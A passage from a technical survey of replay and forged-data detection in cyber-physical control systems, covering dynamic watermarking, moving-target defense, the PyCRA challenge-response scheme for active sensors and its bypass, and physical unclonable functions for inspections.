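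The defender can also make successive nudges similar, so that they keep the same sign for a while. Their effects on the gap between the two days' predictions then add up, whereas many of the effects of independent nudges cancel. This doesn't increase the control cost in the room, because with an LQG controller the cost added by the nudges depends only on their variance. For a one-state plant with positive $\mathcal{A}$, persistence can multiply the variance of the gap by at most $(1+\mathcal{A})/(1-\mathcal{A})$. This limit is 1.34 in the room, where $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.146, but it would be 19 if $\mathcal{A}$ were 0.9.

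Weerakkody and colleagues show in their Bernoulli–Gaussian paper that the best correlated signal for larger plants is a noisy oscillation at a single frequency. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how long the oscillation stays regular. Values near 1 improve detection, but at exactly 1 the signal is a pure sine wave, and an attacker who learns its starting point can predict all of it. In the room, if each nudge has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the defender gets most of the possible gain, about 30 percent. But an attacker who learns one nudge can then predict 81 percent of the variance of the next. This seems a poor trade for the room, but it might be a good one for a plant with a slow residual.

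### Sending the signal less often and stopping early

A watermark costs money every minute, even though there is almost never an attack. To reduce this cost, Naha and colleagues cite a 2020 schedule by Fang and others that periodically switches the watermark on and off. Whether this helps depends on the test. Running $s = 0.2$ for a quarter of the time costs 6.5 percent, the same as running $s = 0.05$ continuously. The size test then needs about 7,500 minutes instead of 27,000, because its evidence grows with the square of the watermark's variance, which favors short, strong bursts. The correlation test needs about 1,100 minutes either way.

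A defender who already uses the correlation test gains little from bursts except less wear on the equipment. Bursts also leave quiet periods in which a replay goes unnoticed. If the bursts come at regular times, an attacker can fit short replays between them, so the defender should at least randomize the timing.

Sequential detection reduces the number of readings instead. It stops once the data are conclusive, which in some runs happens well before a fixed window of 285 readings would end. The standard method for a single check of whether a channel is live is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It keeps the same kind of running total as the cumulative sum test, but never resets it, and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. With $s = 0.2$ and error rates of 1 percent in both directions, the test needs about 110 readings on average for the room, although an unlucky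 run can take much longer.

Continuous monitoring saves less. The cumulative sum test of Naha and colleagues has a worst-case average delay of approximately

$$\frac{\ln(\text{average number of readings between false alarms})}{D_{\text{known}}} .$$

In the room $D_{\text{known}}$ is 0.042. Back-to-back windows of 285 readings, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, produce one false alarm per 28,500 readings on average. At that rate the formula gives a delay of about 245 readings, while the windows take about 285 on average because a replay usually begins partway through one. By the same formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 55 readings to the delay.

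### Redesigning the controller, the commands or the sensor

The designs so far add noise to an already tuned controller. Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, design the watermark and the controller together, alternately improving each while holding the other fixed. They simulated a chemical process with three tanks and four actuators, and measured detection with the same trace as in the design problem above. Equal noise on every actuator gave 3.12, optimizing the watermark raised this to 3.18, and redesigning the controller as well raised it to 3.36, all at about the same output variation. The total gain of 8 percent is modest, and the watermark in this example was so large that it raised the measure of output variation from 0.01 to 111. Chen and colleagues extend joint design to nonlinear plants,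 also in simulation, and include the observer that estimates the plant's state.

Weerakkody and colleagues randomly drop some of the control packets sent to the plant. Dropping a command has the same effect as adding a signal that exactly cancels it, and a recording from another day contains the effects of different drops. They compared signals with and without drops on randomly generated plants, at total extra costs of 15, 45 and 105 percent in one of them. Drops raised the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate for both the chi-squared and the correlation detector. However, they also lengthened the average time to detection, and at the drop probabilities used, more than half of all commands are lost. On a plant that is unstable without control, too many drops make the control cost infinite.

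In the one example available, delayed feedback appears to raise the control cost less than Gaussian noise does. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, add a small multiple of an old state estimate to each command and choose the estimate's age at random, between 50 and 200 steps. In their simulation of the three-tank process, the control cost was 0.79 without a watermark, 0.87 with delayed feedback (about 10 percent higher) and 1.04 with Gaussian noise (about 32 percent higher). They had tuned the Gaussian noise to give a comparable detection rate. Part of the difference may come from correlation, since estimates of a slow process change slowly, so correlated noise would be a fairer comparison. Delayed feedback can also destabilize the plant, so the designer must check a stability condition before using it.

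Marking the sensor's output does not worsen control, but it exposes a replay only if the recording is injected downstream of the marking step. In *Detection and Isolation of Replay Attacks through Sensor Watermarking*, Ferrari and Teixeira (2017) pass each reading through a filter whose secret settings change from time to time, and the receiver applies the inverse filter. Suppose the thermometer reports $y_k + 0.5y_{k-1}$ on Tuesday and $y_k + 0.2y_{k-1}$ on Wednesday. At a steady 20 °C, Tuesday's reports are all 30. If an attacker replays them on Wednesday, the receiver's inverse filter settles at 30/1.2 = 25 °C.

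The receiver can also work out when the attacker made the recording by finding which old settings fit it. Control performance doesn't suffer as long as both filters reset whenever the settings change. But different settings don't guarantee detection, because the distortion depends on the recorded signal. If the thermometer reported only small deviations from 20 °C, the wrong filter would only reshape some noise. Ferrari and Teixeira later liken their approach to authentication with weak cryptographic guarantees (*A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, 2020).

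### Learning the plant while watermarking it

The optimal signal depends on the plant's matrices, which many operators don't know. Liu and colleagues estimate them using the watermark. The controller injects random nudges and measures how the readings respond one step later, two steps later and so on. It then computes the best watermark for those estimates and repeats the process. In the room at $s = 0.2$, estimating the immediate effect of a nudge with a standard error of 10 percent would take about 1,300 readings, or 22 hours.

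Learning and detection conflict because the optimal watermark nudges the actuators in a single pattern, which reveals nothing about the plant's response to other patterns. The algorithm therefore starts with a broader signal and gradually narrows it. Liu and colleagues prove that if the signal narrows slowly enough, the estimates still converge to the true values and the watermark to the optimal one.

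The proof in the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues assumes that no one attacks the system while it is learning. If an attacker replays readings from the start, the algorithm would learn that the nudges have no effect and would then accept recordings as normal. An operator who suspects an intruder should learn the plant's responses from sensors that the intruder cannot reach.

### Trials

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tried a watermark on WADI, a scaled-down city water network in Singapore. It supplies six consumer tanks, each with a flow meter and an adjustable inlet valve. Earlier experiments on WADI had shown that an attacker could steal water undetected by replaying all the sensor readings and valve positions that the detector used.

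The researchers overrode the normal valve controllers and set each valve to a random opening between 25 and 45 percent. They chose this range after experiments showed that the flow hardly varied below about 20 percent and was already near its maximum above 45 percent. Each setting also had to last long enough for the flow to settle. For detection, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the residuals in blocks of 10 to 500 readings. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

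With blocks of 10, the detection rate ranged from 53 to 88 percent across the six consumers. With blocks of 250, it was 100 percent for five consumers and 71 percent for the sixth. Blocks of 500 raised the sixth consumer's rate to only 81 percent. The results table does not include false-alarm rates.

This is good evidence that real valves and flow meters can carry a watermark, but the attack was easier to catch than the one in the theory. The replayed data came from normal operation without a watermark, so the test only had to detect that the extra variation was missing. A recording made while the valves were already moving at random would have the right distribution and could pass. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider this case. Comparing the readings with the actual sequence of valve settings, as the correlation test does, would address it.

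They also note that moving the valves more often uses more energy and wears the valves out faster, though they cite industrial valves that draw 0.1 watts and last for over 200 million cycles. Equipment that can only switch fully on or off cannot use this kind of watermark.

More recent work applies watermarks to moving machines. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to set the watermark in machine-tool controllers. It assumes the attacker needs only a recording from the same operating regime as the current job, even if the machine does not hold steady.

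*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tests replayed video from a color-and-depth camera on a robot working near a person. A learned model predicts a compressed version of the next images from the robot's commands, and the detector checks whether the images reflect the secret changes, or watermark, in those commands. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none of 30 without it. With only 30 episodes, the true detection rate with the watermark could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. The replayed video came from a run that started in a matching state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder for a real attacker.

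### Replays that show without added noise

Some researchers argue that the defender does not always need a watermark. Ferrari and Teixeira extend the instability condition on $\mathcal{A}$ to other linear controllers and detectors. The effect of a replay on the residual fades unless the controller and detector together have an unstable mode that appears in the residual.

Tang, Alvergue and Gu (2015), in *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise*, look for replays in the frequency content of the signals. Their method assumes a stable controller and communication channels that add white Gaussian noise to both commands and readings. This noise could help, for example, if an attacker records readings at the far end of a channel and sends the copy through it again, because the channel would then have added noise twice. An attacker who inserts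 the copy after the channel would avoid this.

A more useful exception arises when the attacker deceives only the monitor. Trapiello and Puig study this case in *Set-based replay attack detection in closed-loop systems*, where the local controller keeps receiving real readings while the anomaly detector receives the recording. They switch the plant's set-point at random as a watermark, but note that a replay may be detectable even without it, because the controller is still reacting to current disturbances and its commands do not match the earlier recording.

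In the room, the thermostat's ordinary adjustments have a variance of about 0.29, which is more than that of the watermark with the 26 percent penalty. If the thermostat receives live readings and only the alarm receives Tuesday's recorded readings, the average normalized squared residual rises from 1 to about 1.36 without any watermark. The size test then needs about 500 readings for 99 percent detection with 1 percent false alarms, compared with 1,900 using that watermark. This works only if the alarm has a trustworthy record of the commands and the thermostat has its own connection to the thermometer that the attacker doesn't tamper with.

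## Attackers who forge readings or learn the signal

The detection rates so far apply to an attacker who plays back a recording. An attacker inside a control network may also have a model of the plant, perhaps from stolen engineering files, or be able to read the commands sent to the actuators. The table ranks attackers by what they have. The size test is the chi-squared detector with a watermark, and the correlation tests compare the readings with the watermark's actual values.

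| What the attacker has | Size test | Correlation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old recordings | Works, but slowly | Work |
| An accurate model of the plant | Can fail | Work |
| A model and some of the inputs | Can fail | Work if the unseen inputs carry enough of the watermark |
| All the inputs but no model | Works until the attacker has a rough model | Work until the attacker has an accurate model |
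| A model and the whole watermark in real time | Fails | Fail |

An attacker with an accurate model can invent readings instead of replaying them. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, explain why this would work perfectly without a watermark. An attacker who controls the sensor knows which readings the controller has received. If they also know the control rule, they can calculate the controller's next command without intercepting anything. They can then simulate the room, with random drafts that the defender cannot tell from real ones, and send the simulated temperatures to the controller.

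With a watermark, the simulated readings lack the response to the nudges. But the size test may miss this, because the attacker also chooses how noisy the invented readings are. In the heated room with $s = 0.2$, the missing response adds about 0.20 to the variance of the residuals. If the invented readings are slightly less noisy than real ones, the variance returns to its normal value of 2.48, and the chi-squared alarm sounds no more often than usual. The correlation test still detects the attack with fewer than 300 readings at the error rates used in the previous section, much as it does for a replay.

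Suppose the room has two heaters with independent nudges of variance 0.1 each, and the attacker can read the commands to one of them. The attacker can include the response to that heater's nudges in the invented readings, but not the response to the other's. If the defender tests each heater separately, detection takes about 550 readings, as it would with half the watermark. The most efficient design from the previous section is much more vulnerable because it multiplies a single random number by a fixed pattern for all the actuators. An attacker who knows the pattern can calculate the entire watermark from one actuator's commands. A defender who worries about leaked commands should give each actuator its own random numbers, even though this usually detects ordinary replays more slowly for the same loss of control performance.

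An attacker who has the model and sees the whole watermark in time can calculate, as the defender does, the temperature that should follow each command, including the nudge, and report it with some invented noise added. These readings contain the right response at the right moment, so no test of the readings alone can expose them, however strong the watermark is. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such an attacker "omniscient and undetectable". A data center operator who receives every test request may be in the same position. But an attacker who learns each nudge only after the next reading is due has to send that reading without the nudge's effect.

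### The two tests of dynamic watermarking

Satchidanandan and Kumar designed dynamic watermarking for a system in which every sensor may report false readings and the attacker may coordinate them all. The defender trusts only the actuators, which add small secret changes to their commands and check the reported readings for the effects.

Take the heated room with a perfect thermometer, so that drafts are the only noise. Let $y'_k$ be the reading the controller receives and $u^*_k$ its ordinary command, without the nudge. The part of each temperature change that the ordinary command does not explain is

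$$r_k = y'_{k+1} - A y'_k - B u^*_k .$$

If the readings are true, this equals $B\Delta u_k + w_k$, the effect of the nudge plus the draft. The defender checks two averages over a long run of $T$ readings:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_k (r_k - B\Delta u_k)^2 \to Q, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_k r_k^2 \to Q + B^2 s .$$

The first test subtracts the known nudges and checks that the remainder has the variance of the drafts. The second leaves the nudges in and checks that the total is larger by the right amount. With $s = 0.2$, the two averages should be 1.0 and 1.2. An attacker who simulates the room without the nudges can adjust the invented drafts to match either value, but not both.

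| Readings | First average (should be 1.0) | Second average (should be 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Simulated, draft variance 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Simulated, draft variance 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Simulated, draft variance 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The guarantee covers any false data, including data from an attacker who watches the true temperature and alters it slightly. Let $f_k$ be the false part, so that $r_k = B\Delta u_k + w_k + f_k$. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the readings pass both tests, then

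$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_k f_k^2 \to 0 ,$$

which means that the false part has zero average power.

The proof rests on what the attacker cannot separate. Write a bar for a long-run average. Expanding the first test gives $\overline{f^2} = -2\,\overline{fw}$, so false data can pass only by canceling part of the real drafts. Combining this with the second test gives $\overline{f\Delta u} = 0$, so the false part must also be uncorrelated with the nudges. But from the true temperature the attacker can work out only the sum of each nudge and draft. Any attempt to cancel the draft therefore cancels some of the nudge as well, in a fixed proportion:

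$$\overline{fw} = \frac{Q}{B^2 s}\;\overline{f\,B\Delta u} .$$

The right side is zero, so the left side and therefore $\overline{f^2}$ must also be zero. This argument fails if the attacker knows the nudges, because the attacker can then subtract them and recover the drafts exactly.

The plant must also be linear, and the defender must know its model. The nudges' values must stay secret, though their distribution can be public. Satchidanandan and Kumar assume secure communication links, so false data can come only from the sensors. For plants with several inputs and outputs, their proof requires sensors that measure the whole state and enough actuators to push every state variable independently. If the noise is Gaussian, a watermark of any strength works given enough time. For other noise, they give the nudges' effect the same distribution as the noise, which doubles the noise variance.

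They also assume that the actuators apply the right commands and that nobody else acts on the plant. This leaves out an important case, in which an attacker disturbs the plant and hides the effect. Effects add up in a linear plant, so an attacker who opens the window and knows exactly how much this cools the room can remove that cooling from the real readings and pass both tests. The altered readings still contain the real response to the watermark, so the attacker never needs to see the watermark. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, note that attacks of this kind require almost full knowledge of the plant, which is hard for an outsider to get but not impossible.

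### What zero average power allows

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many readings. Over 1,000 readings at $s = 0.2$, a false signal with a variance of 0.28, more than a quarter of the variance of the drafts, can shift the correlation with the nudges by only two standard errors. A test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would detect this a little over a third of the time. The errors accumulate from minute to minute, so the reported temperature would typically be wrong by about 1.2 degrees. With 100,000 readings, or ten weeks of data, an equally hard-to-detect signal would make it wrong by about 0.4 degrees.

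The error stays bounded because the room loses a tenth of any temperature difference each minute. Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof that the true state matches the reported one covers only stable plants. If differences grew by 10 percent a minute instead, an initial error of 0.1 degrees would reach 30 degrees after an hour, even though $f_k$ would be zero from the second minute on.

A short attack, however large, also has zero average power over an infinite run. Satchidanandan and Kumar warn that a "sleeper agent" may behave well for a long time before attacking, and that long averages hide bursts, so they recommend repeating the tests on short windows of readings. They also rule out Wald's sequential test, which works against a replay because the defender knows how replayed residuals are distributed, whereas a forger could choose any distribution. Their practical test therefore measures only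 how unlikely the variances and correlations in each window would be in normal operation. It can raise an alarm but never permanently clears a sensor.

### Plants with delays, wind and changing dynamics

Most plants do not have an actuator for every state variable. A car's motor, for example, changes the car's position only by changing its speed. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of such a plant in which Satchidanandan and Kumar's tests pass even though every reading is false. The watermark takes two time steps to reach the sensor, but the correlation test compares each reading only with the watermark from one step earlier.

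To fix this, Hespanhol and colleagues find how many extra steps the watermark needs,

$$k' = \min\{k \ge 0 : C(A+BL)^k B \ne 0\},$$

and then require, for residuals $z_k$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_k z_k z_k^{\top} \to \mathcal{P}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_k z_k\,\Delta u_{k-k'-1}^{\top} \to 0 .$$

This works for any linear plant that the controller can stabilize, as long as the watermark reaches the sensors, but the zero-power guarantee covers a narrower range of attacks. The false readings must combine a fixed fraction of the true ones, possibly zero, with the output of an independent simulation. This includes replays but excludes attackers who adapt to the true readings from moment to moment. The proof also requires a watermark that varies independently in every input direction, and the single-pattern design's watermark does not.

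Disturbances that the model leaves out can make the test useless. Hespanhol and colleagues simulated a car in wind that persisted from one step to the next. The test could not tell whether there was an attack until they added the wind to its model as an extra state variable. To do this, they needed to know how the wind behaves statistically, but not its actual speed. Those statistics may be hard to get for a plant with many unfamiliar disturbances.

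The model of a car's motion also changes as the car turns and accelerates. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues handle this by rescaling each residual by its normal spread at that point in the trip. In 100 simulated runs without an attack, the older test's statistic rose and fell along the route, while the rescaled one stayed steady. They set the alarm threshold to allow at most one false alarm per 50 seconds of driving, or up to 72 an hour, which is far too many for a car that stops at every alarm.

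*Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019), by Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, considers a vehicle with an accurate satellite-based sensor that an attacker can deceive and a cruder onboard sensor that the attacker can't reach. An alarm makes the vehicle switch to the onboard sensor. A threshold with a constant false-alarm rate would keep triggering needless switches forever, so the paper derives tests that, for noise of limited size, raise only a finite number of false alarms if there is never an attack. It also relates the size of an attack to the chance of detecting it with a finite amount of data. After switching, the vehicle must keep using the onboard sensor for a minimum time, because rapid switching can destabilize it even if the controller is stable with either sensor alone.

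### Trials on vehicles

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tested dynamic watermarking on a Segway robot that drove down a 16-meter hallway at 0.6 meters per second. They calibrated the detectors on 40 normal runs without a watermark and repeated the runs with one. They then ran each of two attacks ten times with the watermark and ten times without it, for a total of 40 attacked runs.

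One attack added random noise to the readings. The other replaced the readings with the output of a simulation whose noise kept the normal distribution of the residuals. The three detectors were the chi-squared detector, a cumulative sum of squared residuals, and a weighted moving average of recent residuals. The ranges below cover false-alarm settings from 1 to 5 percent and several tunings of each of the last two detectors.

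| Detector | Alarm rate, added noise | Alarm rate, simulated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 47–69% | 0–3% |
| Cumulative sum | 51–99% | 0% |
| Moving average | 32–62% | 0–3% |
| Dynamic watermarking | 100% | 95–100% |

The rates are shares of time steps, so they do not show how many separate attacks each detector would catch. The three older detectors ran only on data without a watermark, so the comparison shows that a watermark with the right test beats no watermark, but not how much of the advantage comes from the test. Still, the experiment used a real robot with an imperfect model, and the watermark clearly exposed readings that otherwise looked normal.

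The forged residuals looked too normal because they followed a Gaussian distribution, which real residuals from the robot did not quite do. The older detectors raised fewer alarms during this attack than in ordinary driving. A cumulative-sum detector that normally raises an alarm in 5 percent of time steps raised none. A defender could have watched for this drop in alarms, although an attacker who knew the noise better would have avoided causing it.

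The watermark nearly doubled the robot's average location error, from 2.6 to 5.1 centimeters. Porter, Joshi and colleagues call the loss of performance imperceptible, which is fair for a robot in a hallway.

*Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Dey and colleagues, 2020) tested replays on moving vehicles. The researchers improved the time-varying test to allow for delays and for the correlation between successive residuals. In a detailed car simulator, a car followed a 1,137-meter route at up to 7 meters per second. After 50 seconds, the attacker replaced the true readings with a recording from an earlier run, blending from one to the other over 0.15 seconds. The researchers repeated this 200 times. They also ran 20 attacks on a one-tenth-scale rover driving around a 38.8-meter track at up to 1.8 meters per second.

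Both tests used thresholds that gave alarms in 0.2 percent of time steps without an attack. The test statistic rose above the threshold and stayed there after the effects of the switch to the recording had faded. Neither replay needed a steady state, because each recording came from the same route at the same point in the trip. The defender also relied on repeated trips, because the researchers estimated the normal spread of the residuals from 100 earlier runs of the rover. This is practical for a bus on a fixed route but not for a car that can go anywhere.

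A full-size car can carry a watermark too, and a sensor outside the car can detect it. In a field experiment on the runways of a Texas A&M University campus, *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) used random changes in a self-driving car's braking to tell it apart from a human-driven car. A roadside radar measured both cars' speeds, and the tests correctly identified which radar track contained the watermark. The experiment did not include an attacker, and the tests had only two cars to choose from.

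### Attackers who learn the plant

An attacker without a model can try to build one by watching the system. If the attacker only copies the statistics of past readings, the defender can make the copy outdated by changing the watermark's strength from time to time. This doesn't help against an attacker who estimates the plant's coefficients, because those stay the same.

Khojasteh and colleagues analyze an attacker who can read every sensor and every command but does not know the coefficient $A$. The attacker first watches passively to compute an estimate $\hat{A}$, then takes over the plant and sends the controller readings simulated from $\hat{A}$ and the controller's real commands. A watermark gives no protection once the estimate is good, because the commands used in the simulation include the watermark.

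The defender subtracts the predicted temperature from each received reading and checks whether the variance of what remains is close to that of the drafts. During the attack, the remainder is the attacker's invented draft plus $(\hat{A}-A)y'_k$. The average square therefore becomes

$$Q + (\hat{A}-A)^2\,\overline{y'^2} ,$$

and the attack succeeds if the second term is smaller than the defender's tolerance.

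In the heated room with a perfect thermometer, the true $A$ is 0.9. Suppose the defender averages over 1,000 readings and accepts a variance between 0.9 and 1.1, which gives false alarms about 2.5 percent of the time. An attacker whose estimate of $A$ is between about 0.58 and 1.15 would keep the average within this band. An attacker who records the temperature and the commands for one hour can estimate $A$ with a standard error of 0.12, so the estimate falls in that range about 98 percent of the time.

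A better test would make the attacker's task much harder. The error term is proportional to the received reading, so the defender can look for a correlation between the remainder and the reading. Over 1,000 readings, an error of 0.06 in $\hat{A}$ shifts this correlation by two standard errors. To be reasonably sure of a smaller error, the attacker would have to observe about 1,000 readings too. Khojasteh and colleagues justify the defender's advantage by noting that the controller's designers have had much longer to study the plant. For a plant with one state, they also prove an upper limit on how often an attacker can succeed with any learning method.

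They suggest slowing the attacker down by adding what they call a privacy-enhancing signal to the commands. This signal is meant to make the plant harder to learn while the attacker watches, whereas a watermark is meant to mark the readings. An ordinary watermark can make the plant easier to learn, because the nudges make the temperature vary more and an attacker who can read them learns more from each reading, just as the defender did when using the watermark to identify the plant. With $s = 0.2$, the attacker in the room would need about a sixth fewer readings for the same accuracy. Encrypting the commands would help more, where the equipment allows it.

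### Changing the plant itself

If the attacker may already have a good model of the system, the defender can make that model wrong by changing the system itself at times or in ways the attacker cannot predict. This approach is called moving-target defense.

Suppose the defender opens and closes a vent in the room at random, using controls that the attacker cannot read. $A$ is 0.9 when the vent is closed and 0.8 when it is open. An attacker who sees every heater command but always uses the closed-vent model has a value of $A$ that is 0.1 too high whenever the vent is open. The correlation test from the previous example detects an error of this size at more than three standard errors over 1,000 open-vent readings. The attacker can try to infer the vent's position from the true temperatures, but has to start again after each change. Frequent changes favor the defender, who knows every position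 and can combine evidence across changes.

This also works against an attacker who opens a window and removes its effect from the real readings. If the controller sees only the corrected readings, a window that cools the room by one degree per minute eventually lowers the temperature by 10 degrees with the vent closed, but by only 5 with it open. An attacker who kept adding 10 degrees while the vent was open would report a temperature 5 degrees too high.

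Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues distinguish several versions of the defense in their review. A defender can switch at random among redundant sensors, which works well if the attacker controls only a few of them but otherwise adds little to an ordinary residual alarm. Randomly changing the control rule is similar to adding a watermark. It can expose most attacks but not a zero-dynamics attack, in which the harm never shows up in the measurements. For example, the attacker might cool a bedroom behind a closed door while the only thermometer is in the living room. The thermometer still responds correctly to every change in the heater's output, so dynamic watermarking cannot detect this attack either.

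Changing the plant's dynamics can in principle expose every type of attack they consider, including this one, since opening the bedroom door at random would let the cold reach the thermometer. Many plants have nothing like a vent or a door to adjust, so some designs attach an auxiliary system with changing dynamics to the plant and monitor its response. According to Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, these designs require secure knowledge of the plant's state at the plant itself, so they do not cover a plant that depends on vulnerable networked sensors. Dynamics that change over time also change the normal level of the alarm statistic, and the designs they reviewed used hand-tuned thresholds to account for this.

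## Challenge-response probes for sensors and inspected sites

An occasional challenge can provide as much evidence in one reading as a continuous watermark does in hundreds. In the heated room, with a watermark of variance 0.2, the correlation test needed 285 readings to bring the rates of false alarms and missed replays down to 1 percent each. A single burst of heat, 7.3 units above the controller's command for a minute, achieves the same error rates with the next reading. During a replay, that reading's residual is about 7.3 degrees too low, or 4.6 times its normal spread.

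By the cost formula for nudges, though, the burst costs about 133, only slightly less than the roughly 141 for 285 minutes of the watermark. Both the cost and the evidence grow with the square of the nudge, so a given amount of evidence costs about the same with either method. The challenge gives a faster answer but, like a watermark sent in bursts, leaves gaps between checks.

An attacker who reads the true temperature will almost certainly notice a 7-degree jump. A challenge therefore works only if the attacker doesn't have time to switch back to the real readings or fake the right response.

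### Switching off a sensor's own signal

Some sensors can issue a challenge without disturbing the plant. A thermometer is a passive sensor, which measures energy that is already there. An active sensor, such as a radar or an ultrasonic range finder, sends out energy and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme for active sensors that they first published in 2015. They designed it to catch attackers who tamper with the physical signal before the sensor turns it into numbers, as with the candle under the thermometer. Their main example is a car's antilock brakes, which use magnetic sensors to measure each wheel's speed. In a simulation of braking on ice, an attacker made one rear wheel appear slower than it was, and the car skidded off the road.

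An active sensor measures an object by the energy it reflects. The object emits none of its own, so the returning signal should disappear when the sensor stops transmitting. PyCRA therefore switches off the sensor's emission for a few milliseconds at a random moment and checks whether a signal still arrives, which would mean that someone else is transmitting.

A careful attacker watches the sensor's emission and stops transmitting when it stops. But any transmitter takes some time to shut off, and the attacker can't start shutting down early because the sensor stops at a random moment. The false signal therefore continues briefly after the real one ends, and the sensor can detect it then.

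In practice, the sensor's own emission also takes time to die away, and this can hide the attacker's. PyCRA's second detector uses a model of the sensor to predict how the signal should fade. It averages the squared differences between the readings $y_t$ and the predictions $\hat{y}_t$ over the $T$ readings taken during the silence,

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 ,$$

and raises an alarm if $g$ exceeds a threshold. In one example, the attacker's signal vanished within 2 milliseconds, while the sensor's own took about 15 times as long. The residual still revealed the attack.

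To test the detector, Shoukry and colleagues built a wheel-speed sensor with a hand-wound coil and placed it beside a motor-driven toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7. The passing teeth produced a 71 Hz signal. A second coil, acting as the attacker, injected a false signal that swept from 60 to just over 400 Hz and shut off soon after the sensor went silent. In more than 30 experiments, they varied how long the attacker took to shut off and how often the sensor took readings. They report accuracy curves instead of a single detection rate. At 10,000 readings per second, the detector accurately told attacked signals from normal ones if the attacker needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to shut off. At 30,000 readings per second, 100 to 200 microseconds were enough. These times span roughly three to seven readings. From a survey of commercial coils, the researchers concluded that any coil strong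 enough for this attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to shut off.

The silences can also help the sensor recover the true wheel speed. During an attack, the signal contains two strong frequencies, and at first the sensor can't tell which one comes from the wheel. In a silence, only the true one fades as the model predicts. Identifying the false frequency took longer than detecting the attack. In over 90 experiments, the sensor could generally identify it accurately only when the attacker took at least 10 to 15 milliseconds to shut off. Against a faster attacker, the sensor can raise an alarm but can't reliably filter out the false signal.

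Shoukry and colleagues also propose a "confusion phase," in which the sensor resumes after each silence at reduced strength for a random time before returning to full strength. The attacker has to notice that the sensor is transmitting again before resuming the false signal, and a weak signal is harder to detect in noise. Cutting the amplitude by a factor of $\beta$ makes the attacker's delay $\beta^2$ times as long, so at a third of the strength it is nine times as long. During this delay, the sensor gets clean readings. An attacker who guesses to save time will sometimes transmit during a silence. If this happens in a fraction $\alpha$ of challenges, the chance of exposure over $K$ challenges is at least $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $K = 100$, this lower bound is 63 percent.

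However, the confusion phase mostly delays the attacker's return. A silence that begins from full strength is still easy to notice.

### Attackers who react between two readings

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that a fast enough attacker can bypass PyCRA completely. A digital sensor takes readings at fixed intervals, and a signal that ends between two readings is absent from the second. At 200,000 readings per second, a rate that Shoukry and colleagues say high-end microcontrollers can reach, the interval is 5 microseconds. An attacker who sees the emission drop and shuts off within that time is silent by the next reading. The attacker can react as soon as the drop starts, without waiting for the emission to reach zero.

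The researchers tried this on a commercial infusion pump, which uses infrared light to count drops of fluid. They ran PyCRA's checks on an Arduino Uno, a cheap microcontroller board. The attacker used another Arduino with an infrared LED, a light sensor and a simple comparator circuit. According to a summary of *Sampling Race*, this equipment could react in as little as 2.8 microseconds. The detector that models the sensor's fading signal also fails if the attacker's signal can fade within one sampling interval.

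This doesn't overturn the results for the wheel sensor, because the current in a large coil takes time to die away, while an LED shuts off almost at once. The defender's advantage therefore depends on the type of sensor. Faster sampling could restore that advantage for the drop counter. To be sure of one reading within 2.8 microseconds, the sensor would need to take about 360,000 readings per second, and several times as many to get the three to seven readings that the wheel detector used. But attackers can buy faster parts too, and Shoukry and colleagues acknowledge that better equipment will help them, although physics sets a lower limit on their delay.

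The only secret in PyCRA is the timing of the challenge. The attacker already knows that the right response is silence, and because the sensor's emission reaches the attacker as well as the object, the attacker can detect the challenge as soon as it begins. The defender can then rely only on measuring the attacker's delay in responding, which the attacker tries to shorten. The attacker is in much the same position as one who sees the whole of a continuous watermark in real time, except that the PyCRA attacker's hardware adds a small delay.

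*Sampling Race* suggests using several types of sensors, or shielding the emitter, the receiver and the object so no outside signal can get in. These measures might stop an outsider, but not someone who owns the site. PyCRA assumes that the attacker can't touch the sensor's hardware or software and that nobody has tampered with the measured object. An inspector at someone else's facility can't assume either.

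### Objects whose responses nobody can predict

At an inspected site, the party that might cheat has to carry out the challenge and so always sees it. The inspector therefore needs a challenge whose correct response is hard to fake even for someone who knows the challenge. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can provide one. It is an object whose random microscopic irregularities determine its response to each of a huge number of inputs. Nobody, including the manufacturer, should be able to copy the object or calculate its responses without having it.

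Rührmair (2014), in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, proposed using such objects to prove physical facts about a distant place. The verifier prepares a "witness object", records some of its responses, and gives it to the prover, the party that must answer. The object contains no secret key, and the prover may open and study it.

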